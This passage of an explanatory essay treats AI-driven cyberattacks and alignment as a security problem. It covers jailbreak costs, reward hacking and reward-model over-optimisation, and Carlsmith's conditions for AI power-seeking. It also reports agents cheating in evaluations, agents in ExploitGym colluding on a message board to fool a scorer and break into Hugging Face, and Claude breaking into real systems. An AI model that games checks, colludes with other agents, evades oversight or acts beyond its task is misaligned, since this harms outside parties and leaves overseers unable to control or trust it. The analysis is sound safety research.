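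Costs have mattered least where attackers can turn a flaw directly into money. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, so an attacker who exploits one can take the money at once. Herley thought the difficulty of emptying bank accounts limited fraud, but that difficulty is absent here. Cheng and colleagues tested models on simulations of 12 contracts that thieves had attacked in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all of them and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next best model.

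### Who gets the cheaper attacks

So far the companies with the strongest models have tried to let defenders use them first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. OpenAI checks the identity of people who want its specialised security models and monitors what they do. It released Astra widely, but its *Safety overview* (2026) says it strengthened the protections against harmful use. OpenAI also initially reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers.

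These protections also make AI models harder for criminals to use. *ExploitGym* normally switched off the companies' filters. When it turned OpenAI's back on, they stopped GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. But the requests in these tests were openly for exploits, and a criminal would try to disguise them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for Sol. A patient attacker with a supply of new accounts might still get some help from the 8.5% of attempts that it didn't refuse.

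These access restrictions don't apply to a model that anyone can download, and its developer can't take it back or see what people do with it. Ament, Edelman and Barry reported that such a model produced an attack on Firefox for about $1,000. The companies' own tests can also go wrong, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking evaluation. So restricting access gives defenders a head start, and how much that helps depends on what they do before similar models spread.

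### The case that defenders can win

Mozilla thinks that defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively". Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of an expert's time looking for a single flaw, while defenders' automated tools missed many of the flaws that experts could find by reading the code. If a model can find all of those flaws cheaply, attackers no longer gain an advantage by spending months on the search.

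Mozilla had found no kind of vulnerability that people could discover but Mythos Preview could not. An excellent human researcher could also have found everything the model did. Firefox consists of parts that people can understand, so Mozilla expects the number of flaws to be finite and believes it can eventually find them all.

The 271 fixes were certainly useful. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws as high severity, and it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April alone. But finding many flaws is poor evidence that few remain. Google's engineers and outside researchers have examined V8 intensively for years, and OpenAI's models still found new vulnerabilities there in the summer of 2026. The evidence would be more convincing if a stronger model searched Firefox and found very little.

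Mozilla also acknowledges in a footnote that programs may become too complicated for people to understand if AI writes more of the code. New flaws could then appear as fast as better models find the old ones.

Formal verification can remove the need to search for some flaws. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. Such proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of labour; the one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI models that write proofs could reduce that labour, and nobody would have to trust the models, because the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow.

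Unlike a search for flaws, a proof remains as effective against a cleverer attacker. If a program has been proved unable to make a certain memory error, even a model a thousand times better than Astra won't find one. But the guarantee covers only what was proved, so it doesn't protect against stolen passwords or a program that correctly follows a badly written specification.

### Whether the fixes arrive

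Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can do both because it controls the code, pays people to fix it and sends updates directly to its users.

Few open-source projects are in that position. Anthropic estimated that by late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some of the delay was normal, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some patches. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers said they were overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies fixing their own code made more than 2,100 patches in three weeks using a publicly available model.

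A patch creates a danger for anyone who doesn't install it. Carlini and colleagues call a patch a roadmap to the flaw it fixes. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take days or weeks, and AI has made it much faster. Each new fix therefore shows attackers another flaw they can exploit on systems that haven't been updated. A hospital that takes three months to test each update may be worse off after Mozilla fixes many flaws in a month than it was when nobody knew about them.

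This is the strongest reason to think that attackers will do well for a while. Their work is also simpler. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and can accept an exploit that crashes half the computers it targets, while a maintainer has to keep the program working for everyone. Attackers who find software too well defended can still buy a stolen password, as Pesoli and colleagues point out.

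Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now run them continuously on important software and have benefited more.

Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian shows how attackers could gain first and defenders later. At Anderson's rates, Paddy finds one of the program's million bugs each year and Brian finds 10,000. Suppose AI makes them both *k* times as fast. Paddy now finds *k* bugs. If Brian immediately fixes everything he finds, the chance that he has missed any particular bug is e<sup>−*k*/100</sup>, so the average number that Paddy can still use is

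*k*·e<sup>−*k*/100</sup>

The last column of the table shows what happens if one in ten of Brian's fixes never reaches the computer that Paddy wants to attack.

| Speed-up for both (*k*) | Share of bugs Brian misses | Bugs Paddy can use | With one fix in ten not installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 100 |

At first the faster tools mostly help Paddy, the attacker, because Brian, the defender, still misses most of the bugs. Once Brian can find nearly all of them, Paddy has almost none left to use. Mozilla forecasts this outcome, and Anthropic warns of a difficult transition before it. But if a tenth of the fixes never arrive, Paddy still has 100 usable bugs, and he gets more as both sides become faster.

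A head start also helps Brian, the defender, a great deal. If he alone becomes 100 times as fast at finding bugs, there is only a 37% chance that he has missed the single bug found by Paddy, the attacker. If Paddy has the same tools, Paddy has 37 bugs to choose from that Brian has missed.

The numbers are only illustrative, because real bugs are not all equally hard to find and programmers keep adding new ones. Most defenders also have less of an advantage than Brian, who starts with 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings may be able to test it less than its attackers can. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want companies that depend on such libraries to pay for the checking and send maintainers tested patches instead of raw reports. They propose measuring progress by how many fixes maintainers accept per hour they spend, because maintainers'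 time is now harder to buy than another thousand runs of a model.

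## Who or what plays the attacker in AI alignment

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker was a person with a goal, even when a model did most of the searching for a way to reach it. In alignment, the attacker is less obvious. It could be a person who misuses a model, the process that trains the model, or a trained model that pursues its own ends. The effort needed for each attempt differs greatly among the three, so a defence that takes too much effort for a person to beat may hardly slow down a training process.

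### A person misusing a model

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that check inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is a way past these safeguards. Someone looking for one is much like any other attacker, because the search takes time and money, and the person may give up or try a different product.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives figures on how that effort has changed. The Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, trying to get forbidden help with biological misuse. The earlier model took an expert 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for a security expert, the cost rose from $17–$42 to at least $700. This is a one-off cost, because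 the Institute was looking for *universal* jailbreaks, which work on many requests until the developer blocks them.

The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Safeguards had also improved much less at some companies and for other kinds of misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and the effort a company had put into its safeguards mattered more. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives a similar figure for a newer model. The Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request it tried.

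The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. A skilled attacker could probably do better, and FAR.AI tested only some of the attacks it knew about.

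The strongest safeguards therefore cost about 240 times as much to beat as the weakest, but an attacker who needs help from only one capable model will pay the $58, which is displacement again, from one model to another. The Institute also notes that people can cheaply remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded. It still thinks strong safeguards on the best models are useful, because they delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap for everyone.

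### How training finds a scorer's errors

Developers want models to do many things that no simple program can check, such as giving helpful advice. People can judge the advice, but not millions of times a day. So developers usually train the model in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, a learned scorer, to predict those choices.
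3. The main model writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores each one.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the main model writes the next batch.

The reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, so it will be wrong about some answers. Suppose the main model's answers to a question come in three kinds. Ordinary answers deserve a 5, and the reward model gives them a 5. One answer in 100 is excellent, and it deserves and gets a 10. One in 10,000 is nonsense that deserves a 0, but it contains something the reward model overrates, and it gets a 12. If developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, the averages are as follows:

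| Answers generated | Score of the chosen answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model scores 9,999 out of 10,000 answers correctly, so a moderate search for high-scoring answers helps, mostly finding excellent ones. But if the search continues for longer, it mostly finds nonsense, and quality collapses even as the score keeps rising.

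Training can reach that point faster than the table suggests, because once a nonsense answer has scored 12, the algorithm makes similar answers more likely. They might soon be one in 100 answers instead of one in 10,000.

The algorithm in this example only favours whatever scored well. Nobody set out to fool the reward model, and the algorithm has no description of the reward model's errors or plan to look for them. Each try is also nearly free. If generating and scoring an answer costs a tenth of a cent, 10,000 tries cost $10, and the search involves no fatigue or fear of punishment. Developers can't sensibly make the tries more expensive, because they pay for them and need the same search to find excellent answers.

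This is a serious problem for cost-based security, but not every error in a reward model does harm. If the nonsense scored 9 instead of 12, the reward model would still overrate it badly, but the excellent answers would always score higher. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount. The answers are still in the right order, so choosing the one with the highest score does no damage. The harm depends on which answers the errors favour, and a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

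### Experiments on over-optimisation

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as training pushes harder on a flawed scorer. People could not have judged enough answers, so the researchers used one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in their place and treated its scores as the truth. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, they tracked how far training had moved the main model from its starting point, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's answers differ statistically from those it gave before. The gold score at first rose with the square root of this distance, so a model had to move four times as far to gain twice as much, but the score fell as the model moved further.

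Many developers use a penalty on this distance to stop training from moving the main model too far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes it in the standard training procedure. But the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors and also limits how much the main model can improve. The textbook therefore recommends checking the finished system with fresh human judgments and hostile test questions instead of relying on the reward model's score alone.

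In their 2022 study, Gao and colleagues varied the amount of human feedback but didn't find an explicit law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a more recent paper, separates that effect from the effect of how far the model moves. It also cites a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons without a reward model, so leaving it out doesn't remove the problem.

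The quality of the answers may also never improve. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model against a scorer that rewarded surface features, such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which depended on getting the law right, stayed close to zero, averaging 0.03 in the second half of training while the score averaged 1.02. At a tenth of a cent per answer, the 15,000 answers would have cost $15. The researchers chose a scorer with an obvious flaw, so the experiment shows how readily training exploits a flaw, but not how often real reward models have one this bad.

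*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis of other possible patterns, in which quality improves throughout, falls from the beginning, or falls and then recovers, depending on the scorer's errors. It also describes a case in which changing the prompt, without retraining the model, raised the score for how well the model's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had imitated the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects. Any process that tries many options and keeps the highest-scoring one can find a scorer's errors, whether it changes the model, the prompt or only the choice of answer.

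### Whether flawed scorers endanger alignment plans

FAR.AI drew a broad conclusion from such weaknesses in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on other AI systems to help train or check it. A reward model is one such helper. FAR.AI expects every helper to have exploitable flaws, so a plan fails if the main system can find them and training gives it a reason to. It gave its own subjective ratings of several plans:

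| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Have AI systems help people judge the work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitate examples of human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Use a helper only to audit the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because training pushes the system toward better verdicts from the helper. Imitation is safer because it gives the system no score to push up, though FAR.AI expects imitation to reach only about human ability. An auditing tool doesn't directly reward the main system for fooling it. But if developers abandon a training run or change its settings whenever the tool raises an alarm, they gradually select for systems that don't set it off.

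The argument holds even if the main system isn't cunning. FAR.AI says the adversary might in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process", meaning the ordinary training algorithm.

FAR.AI's best evidence that helpers will have flaws comes from the game of Go. Its researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. They used less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and their opponent won 97% of its games. This is a strong result because a Go program is built to withstand an opponent, so it should be unusually hard to exploit. In image recognition, defences had improved only modestly after almost a decade of research. The best systems identified 91% of ordinary pictures correctly, but a leading defence could guarantee the right answer for only 54.6% of pictures if an attacker could make changes too small to see. FAR.AI wrote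 that most attackers can't find a way to take over a major operating system remotely, whereas exploiting a machine-learning system is often "alarmingly easy".

In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve this weakness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never would. These are guesses, but the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every system it tested, which suggests that the weakness was still common years later.

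One critic replied that a reward model only has to correctly rank the answers the current model actually gives, not every possible answer. When training exploits an error in the reward model, the bad answers appear among those that people review. The reviewers mark them down, the developers retrain the reward model, and training continues until it exploits another error. On this view, a weak reward model increases the amount of human feedback training needs but doesn't make training fail.

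In the example with the nonsense answers, suppose people review the winner after every 1,000 tries. There is about a 10% chance each time that the winner is nonsense, and a reviewer who sees it can correct the reward model before much damage is done. If they wait for 100,000 tries, the winner will almost certainly be nonsense.

FAR.AI had partly anticipated this reply. It agreed that fresh feedback helps, but warned that the main system might exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. A few rounds of correction may be enough if marking down one nonsense answer teaches the reward model to reject others like it, but people may never catch up if each kind needs its own correction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the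 last. This supports the critic's claim that refreshing works, but gives no reason to expect it to keep working indefinitely.

The critic also expected companies to fix such failures early, because a model that exploits its scorer is usually a worse product. That seems right for nonsense, which customers notice. But FAR.AI also warned that the main system might learn to give answers that fool people too. Reviewers would then approve the bad answers, and retraining the reward model on their approval would make the reward model worse. The critic's argument depends on people judging the work quickly and correctly, so it is weakest for work that developers give to a model because people can't do it well themselves.

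### A trained model that pursues its own ends

A training algorithm finds an error only by trying answers and seeing which score well. A capable model may be able to work out where a weakness is likely to be, and so need far fewer tries. If the model is misaligned, it might use this ability for something its developers didn't intend. Somebody else would pay for the computing, though an attempt could get the model shut down or retrained.

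Current models sometimes look for forbidden routes to a goal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes security tests in which models had to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set rules. All five models sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (37 of 475 runs) to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). The true rates may be higher because the Institute's automated monitor could miss cases. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has also found agents cheating in evaluations.

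In one case, the Institute had set up a test wrongly, so no model could solve it by the rules. The model being tested tried to get into the Institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alarm. The attempt did no damage, but the Institute says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

It is hard to say whether the training process or the model is doing this searching. Training may have taught the models to look for shortcuts by rewarding earlier ones, but each model then found its own shortcuts in an environment new to it. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't assume any intent to deceive. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks the details of their training had a large effect. The models were pursuing the goal the testers gave them, by means the testers had forbidden. This is evidence that models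 search for ways around rules, but it doesn't show that they have goals of their own.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a more serious incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents in a cyber evaluation "took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". This happened in a small number of the evaluation's 122 runs, which covered seven models. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their developers' filters, so ordinary users would not have met these conditions. It paused its riskiest evaluations, and has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happen. These precautions make sense whether or not the agents had any goal besides the task.

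### Whether training is an adversary

Training has no intent, but it can still defeat a scorer. Yudkowsky argues that strong optimisation strains a design much as an intelligent enemy would. Arbital illustrates this with a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress its sensory data would take up science and art, since discovering a pattern makes data easier to compress. But the AI could get far more reward by having something send it long streams of encrypted zeros, which look random, and then reveal the key. With the key, the AI could compress the whole stream to almost nothing.

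The problem in this example is hard even though nothing in it is hostile, because anyone who says a goal will lead to science is also saying that no other available action scores higher. A bridge designer has to find only one design that stands up, but someone who sets a goal for a powerful optimiser has to be right about every alternative it could find, just as a cipher has to resist every attack an enemy could think of.

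The alignment researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that the comparison with security is misleading. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if an alignment method produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time, the laws that govern training won't change in response. Pope also observed that when people jailbreak a chatbot, the users are searching for attacks, and the chatbot isn't trying to jailbreak itself. He added that no parent would try to raise a child by proving in advance that nothing could ever corrupt the child's values.

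Pope accepts that a misaligned AI could become a real adversary, and that security habits would then be appropriate. He wants alignment research to avoid creating such an AI. Yudkowsky wants that too, so they disagree mainly about how difficult it is and which habits of thought help.

Pope is right that the rules of training stay the same, but a scorer can still become less reliable during a single training run. The nonsense answers went from one in 10,000 to nearly all of the winners. The 99% in Pope's argument is the share of finished models that turn out well, whereas the reward model's 99.99% accuracy applied only to the answers that the main model gave at the start. A method could have a high success rate because its designers had allowed for the way training favors answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly. It is an open question whether they can do that without thinking like an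 attacker.

One critic of Pope argued that training is neutral, but that developers choose what it rewards and what data it uses, and most choices would make the model an adversary. Developers have to choose before they have a model to examine, so the critic concluded that they need the security mindset at that stage. This follows if good choices are rare, but Pope thinks they are fairly common, partly because models that have learned from large amounts of human writing already tend to interpret instructions sensibly.

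A later post, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, tries to make Yudkowsky's side more concrete. Developers who train a model rely on assumptions about what it will learn. If an assumption is false, a model that learns better than its developers may discover this, or something that follows from it. The developers then need the model to behave as if the assumption were true, while training pushes it towards whatever works, so they would be better off with a less capable learner. The post treats this conflict as adversarial even if the model wishes the developers no harm.

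It gives the example of the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. In some groups the insects bred less, as one might expect, but in others the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. Wade's selection favoured small populations regardless of what kept them small, and the insects knew nothing of his experiment.

The post's argument doesn't cover every danger. One reader pointed out that a false assumption about a nuclear reactor can cause an accident even though the reactor learns nothing, and that an intelligent system might discover a false assumption without acting on it. Greater learning ability makes some false assumptions more dangerous, but not necessarily all.

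The post also describes a hypothetical case in which developers train a superhuman programmer, rewarding it for good performance and penalising any security flaws they find in its code. Eventually it writes a program with a flaw too subtle for them to see, gets the full reward, and becomes more likely to write such programs again. But a program with no flaws would earn the same reward. Training favours the hidden flaw only if it improves the score in some other way, for instance because the insecure version runs faster, which is a familiar trade-off in programming. Developers who can't see such flaws also can't measure how often training has produced them.

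## What an attack costs a misaligned model

If training produced a misaligned model that could plan its own break-in, the model would face the same kinds of cost as a human attacker, but the amounts would differ and other people would bear some of the costs.

A model earns no wage and somebody else pays for its computing, so the resource it can run out of is the time its developers let it work on a task. A break-in uses up some of that time, but the model loses something it values only if it cares about the task.

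A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once. If one copy finds an attack that works after 1,000 hours and 500 copies use it, the search averages two hours per copy. Copies that can't communicate may still find the same attack, because they reason alike. Their similarity also helps the developer, who can retrain or restrict every copy after catching one.

To attack each additional target, a model mostly needs more computing power. Other resources remain scarce, such as money, phone numbers and people willing to help, and these may be harder for a model to get than for a human criminal.

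A model that attacks risks shutdown, retraining or the loss of its developer's trust instead of prison, and how much these matter depends on its goals. A model whose only goal is to finish today's task loses little if its developer deletes it tomorrow. A model with a goal that will take ten years could lose everything through retraining, because the retrained model might no longer pursue that goal. If the developer is going to replace the model in six months anyway, shutdown takes away only those six months. Shutdown gives a model no reason for restraint if it expects to gain nothing from staying in service, whereas people mind prison even when they have nothing else to lose.

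### When seeking power would be rational

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what else has to be true before a model would rationally try to seize power. He concentrates on attempts to take over the world but applies the same conditions to smaller steps, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying itself to another computer.

Some of the conditions concern agency. The model has to compare plans, including plans to seize power, then act on the one it chooses and stick to it. It also has to care about some outcome in the world that power would help it achieve, and over a long enough period. A model with five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month. In a fuller essay in 2025, Carlsmith judged that existing agents already met most of these conditions, at least weakly. He was less sure that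 they looked far enough ahead, since many useful tasks are short, but he expected customers to want help with longer ones, such as growing a company over five years.

Finally, the model's incentives have to favour the attempt. Carlsmith describes five quantities, which fit roughly into one inequality:

*p·(W − I) + (1 − p)·L > B*

Here *p* is the model's estimate of its chance of success, *W* is how much it values the world it would then control, and *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying. *L* is the value to it of a failed attempt, and *B* is the value of its best alternative that doesn't involve seizing power. If success is worth 100 and a failed attempt is worth 0, the model needs a chance of success above *B*/(100 − *I*):

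| Value of the best alternative (*B*) | Dislike of the means (*I*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 20 | 50 | 40% |
| 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 60 | 50 | No chance is high enough |

The table shows why Carlsmith thinks developers can combine imperfect measures. They can shape what the model wants as well as its options, by making an attack harder or the alternative better. He compares the model to an employee who could steal from the company's payment system. Companies make theft difficult, and most of their employees also think it is wrong, so companies don't rely on employees being saints or on theft being impossible.

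According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for expecting a takeover skip most of this calculation because they assume an AI that could succeed very easily, in many different ways. Such an AI can ignore what it would lose by failing and choose a route that avoids anything it dislikes doing, so even a tiny advantage over the alternative is enough reason to take over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that wants to make one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has done so. If the AI is already 99.9% sure, a takeover can raise its certainty by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 1% chance of losing the paperclip in a failed attempt would be an expected loss about ten times as large as that gain.

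Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that very fast progress would produce an AI that could take over easily. He also worries about several AI systems acting together, though systems with different goals would have to share the proceeds. If five of them split a prize of 100 equally, each gets 20, so offering each an alternative worth 20 is enough to keep them all from trying. Copies of one model don't have to split anything if they want the same outcome, but each copy might instead want power for itself.

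### Force or trade

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in January 2024 that even an AI able to conquer the world would probably do better by getting rich within the law. If it wanted paperclips, it could sell its work and buy as many as it liked. A long comment under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the same case in more detail, arguing that war is wasteful, that other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist, and that the loser might be shut down. It also argues that most people with conflicting goals already live side by side without ever trying to conquer one another.

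Carlsmith agreed with much of Barnett's argument when a reader put it to him. He said his influential 2021 report had argued weakly from the claim that power is useful to the claim that an AI would seek it. He no longer saw a clean argument that AI systems that can't take over easily would try to, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. But he thought something close to the classic argument still applied to a system that could take over easily by many routes.

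So the two disagree mainly about very powerful systems. Suppose everything that people and an AI could own is worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and the AI has a 90% chance of winning what is left. War is then worth 72 to the AI and 8 to humanity, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI more than 72 and humanity more than 8. This holds however strong the AI is, because peace preserves the 20 that war would destroy, which supports Barnett. But if the AI could win without destroying anything, it would have no such reason to bargain. Even if war would be destructive, a rational bargain could leave humanity with little more than 8.

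Barnett's argument is also about violent or unlawful takeovers. One reader objected that an AI could do enormous harm legally, for instance by lobbying for a law that let its factories overheat the planet. The commenter conceded that the argument doesn't cover people voluntarily handing over control.

A third reader doubted that the peaceful alternative would be worth much to a misaligned AI, because its values might have almost nothing in common with ours. Barnett answers that the AI could trade for what it wanted, but a model that can't own anything has nothing to trade with.

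### Making the alternative worth more

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed changing the law for this reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which people who fear a misaligned AI have a reason to shut it down, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who break them. An AI could then profit from repeated small exchanges, and it would lose all future profits from them if it attacked.

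Giving an AI property and contract rights to deter an attack assumes that it wants things it can buy and cares about the future. It must also trust the courts to enforce its contracts against people, who write the laws and could repeal its rights. People must still have something worth trading for when AI systems can do most work more cheaply. The AI could also use its property to fund an attack. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth 0. With a 15% chance of success, an attack has an expected value of 15, so the AI prefers a peaceful alternative worth 20. If its new rights raise the alternative to 40, but its savings buy enough computing and help to raise the chance of success to 45%, attacking becomes rational.

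A developer could also make a deal with a model without waiting for new laws. It might promise to preserve the model, or to spend money on something the model wants, if the model admits that it is misaligned and works honestly anyway. This works only if the model wants something the developer can provide and believes the promise. If the model thinks a promise worth 40 has a 25% chance of being kept, the promise raises the value of not attacking from 20 to 30.

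The model would have good reason to doubt a developer's offer, because developers control nearly everything it reads and routinely invent scenarios to test it. A developer could make its promises more believable by keeping earlier ones, never faking such an offer in a test, and giving the money to an independent trustee. The developer would still have to check that the model had done its part. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought deals would probably fail at this step, because nobody had a convincing way to check the work of a model that helps develop its own successors.

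A small payment may not tempt a model that could win the whole world, so a further proposal is to train models to be risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a modest sure gain to a small chance of an enormous one. Suppose honest work would certainly earn a model 100 units of resources, while a successful attack would earn a million and a failed one nothing. How likely success must be depends on how much the model values larger amounts:

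| Value the model puts on *x* units | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| *x* | 0.01% |
| √*x* | 1% |
| log(1 + *x*) | 33% |
| *x*/(*x* + 100) | 50% |

With the attitude in the last row, the 100 units are worth half as much to the model as any amount it could seize, so a small offer would deter any attack without a fairly good chance of success. But training has to produce this attitude in a model whose other goals it got wrong. Developers can test how a model behaves with small sums, but it might be less cautious with large ones. The payment must also be safe. If the model thinks the developer will break its promise half the time, the 33% falls to about 17%. A risk-averse model that expects its developer to retrain it might see an attack as the safer choice. And no degree of risk aversion helps if the attack is nearly certain to succeed and worth more than the payment.

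### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran *ExploitGym* with tens of thousands of agents at once, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board they set up, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

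Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve by the rules. *ExploitGym* estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the flaw an agent has to use. Within four hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answer to any task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They then worried that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. They put most of their effort over the next few days into finding out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which eventually led them to Hugging Face.

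OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The penalty they imagined led them to look for a way around it rather than stop cheating, and this harmed another company. This is displacement again, and a developer who adds a check should expect a persistent agent to try to get around it.

The break-in also shows how little effort it takes for one copy's discovery to spread. One agent found a way early on July 11 to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another posted a working version of it. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours quickly joined in.

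METR looked at why 100 of the agents had joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Many had several motives. Nearly all the motives listed concerned getting through the test, though an AI model assigned these labels and METR had little time to check them.

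The agents did consider what they could lose, mainly in terms of their tasks. One agent had prepared a trick that might have fooled the scorer. It estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its own submission, so it dropped the idea. When another agent's run ended abruptly after a risky experiment, others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment, and the agents became more careful with similar ones.

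Agents with little to lose took larger risks. Some agents looked for others that had almost used up their allowance, or that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and asked them to run experiments likely to end those agents' own attempts. One that agreed reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In Carlsmith's terms, its best alternative was worth almost nothing. Its reasoning wasn't purely selfish, though, because the others stood to benefit from what it found out.

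Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts. One refused to take part. Another stopped a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences, though it was involved in other parts of the attack. But doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found none that tried to alert a human. One agent's reason for carrying on was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Reece (2026), attributes much of the behaviour to agents rarely giving up, even on tasks that seemed impossible.

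The investigation had serious limits. Three people worked on it at OpenAI for six days, using about $400,000 of computing. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. The agreed scope also left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

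OpenAI later deactivated the main model, encrypted it and stopped its researchers from using it, which is about as severe as a penalty for a model can be. The agents thought a great deal about what the scorer might do, but METR's account gives little sign that they thought about what OpenAI might do to them.

### Four break-ins by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real systems while taking a hacking test. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In each run, one copy worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

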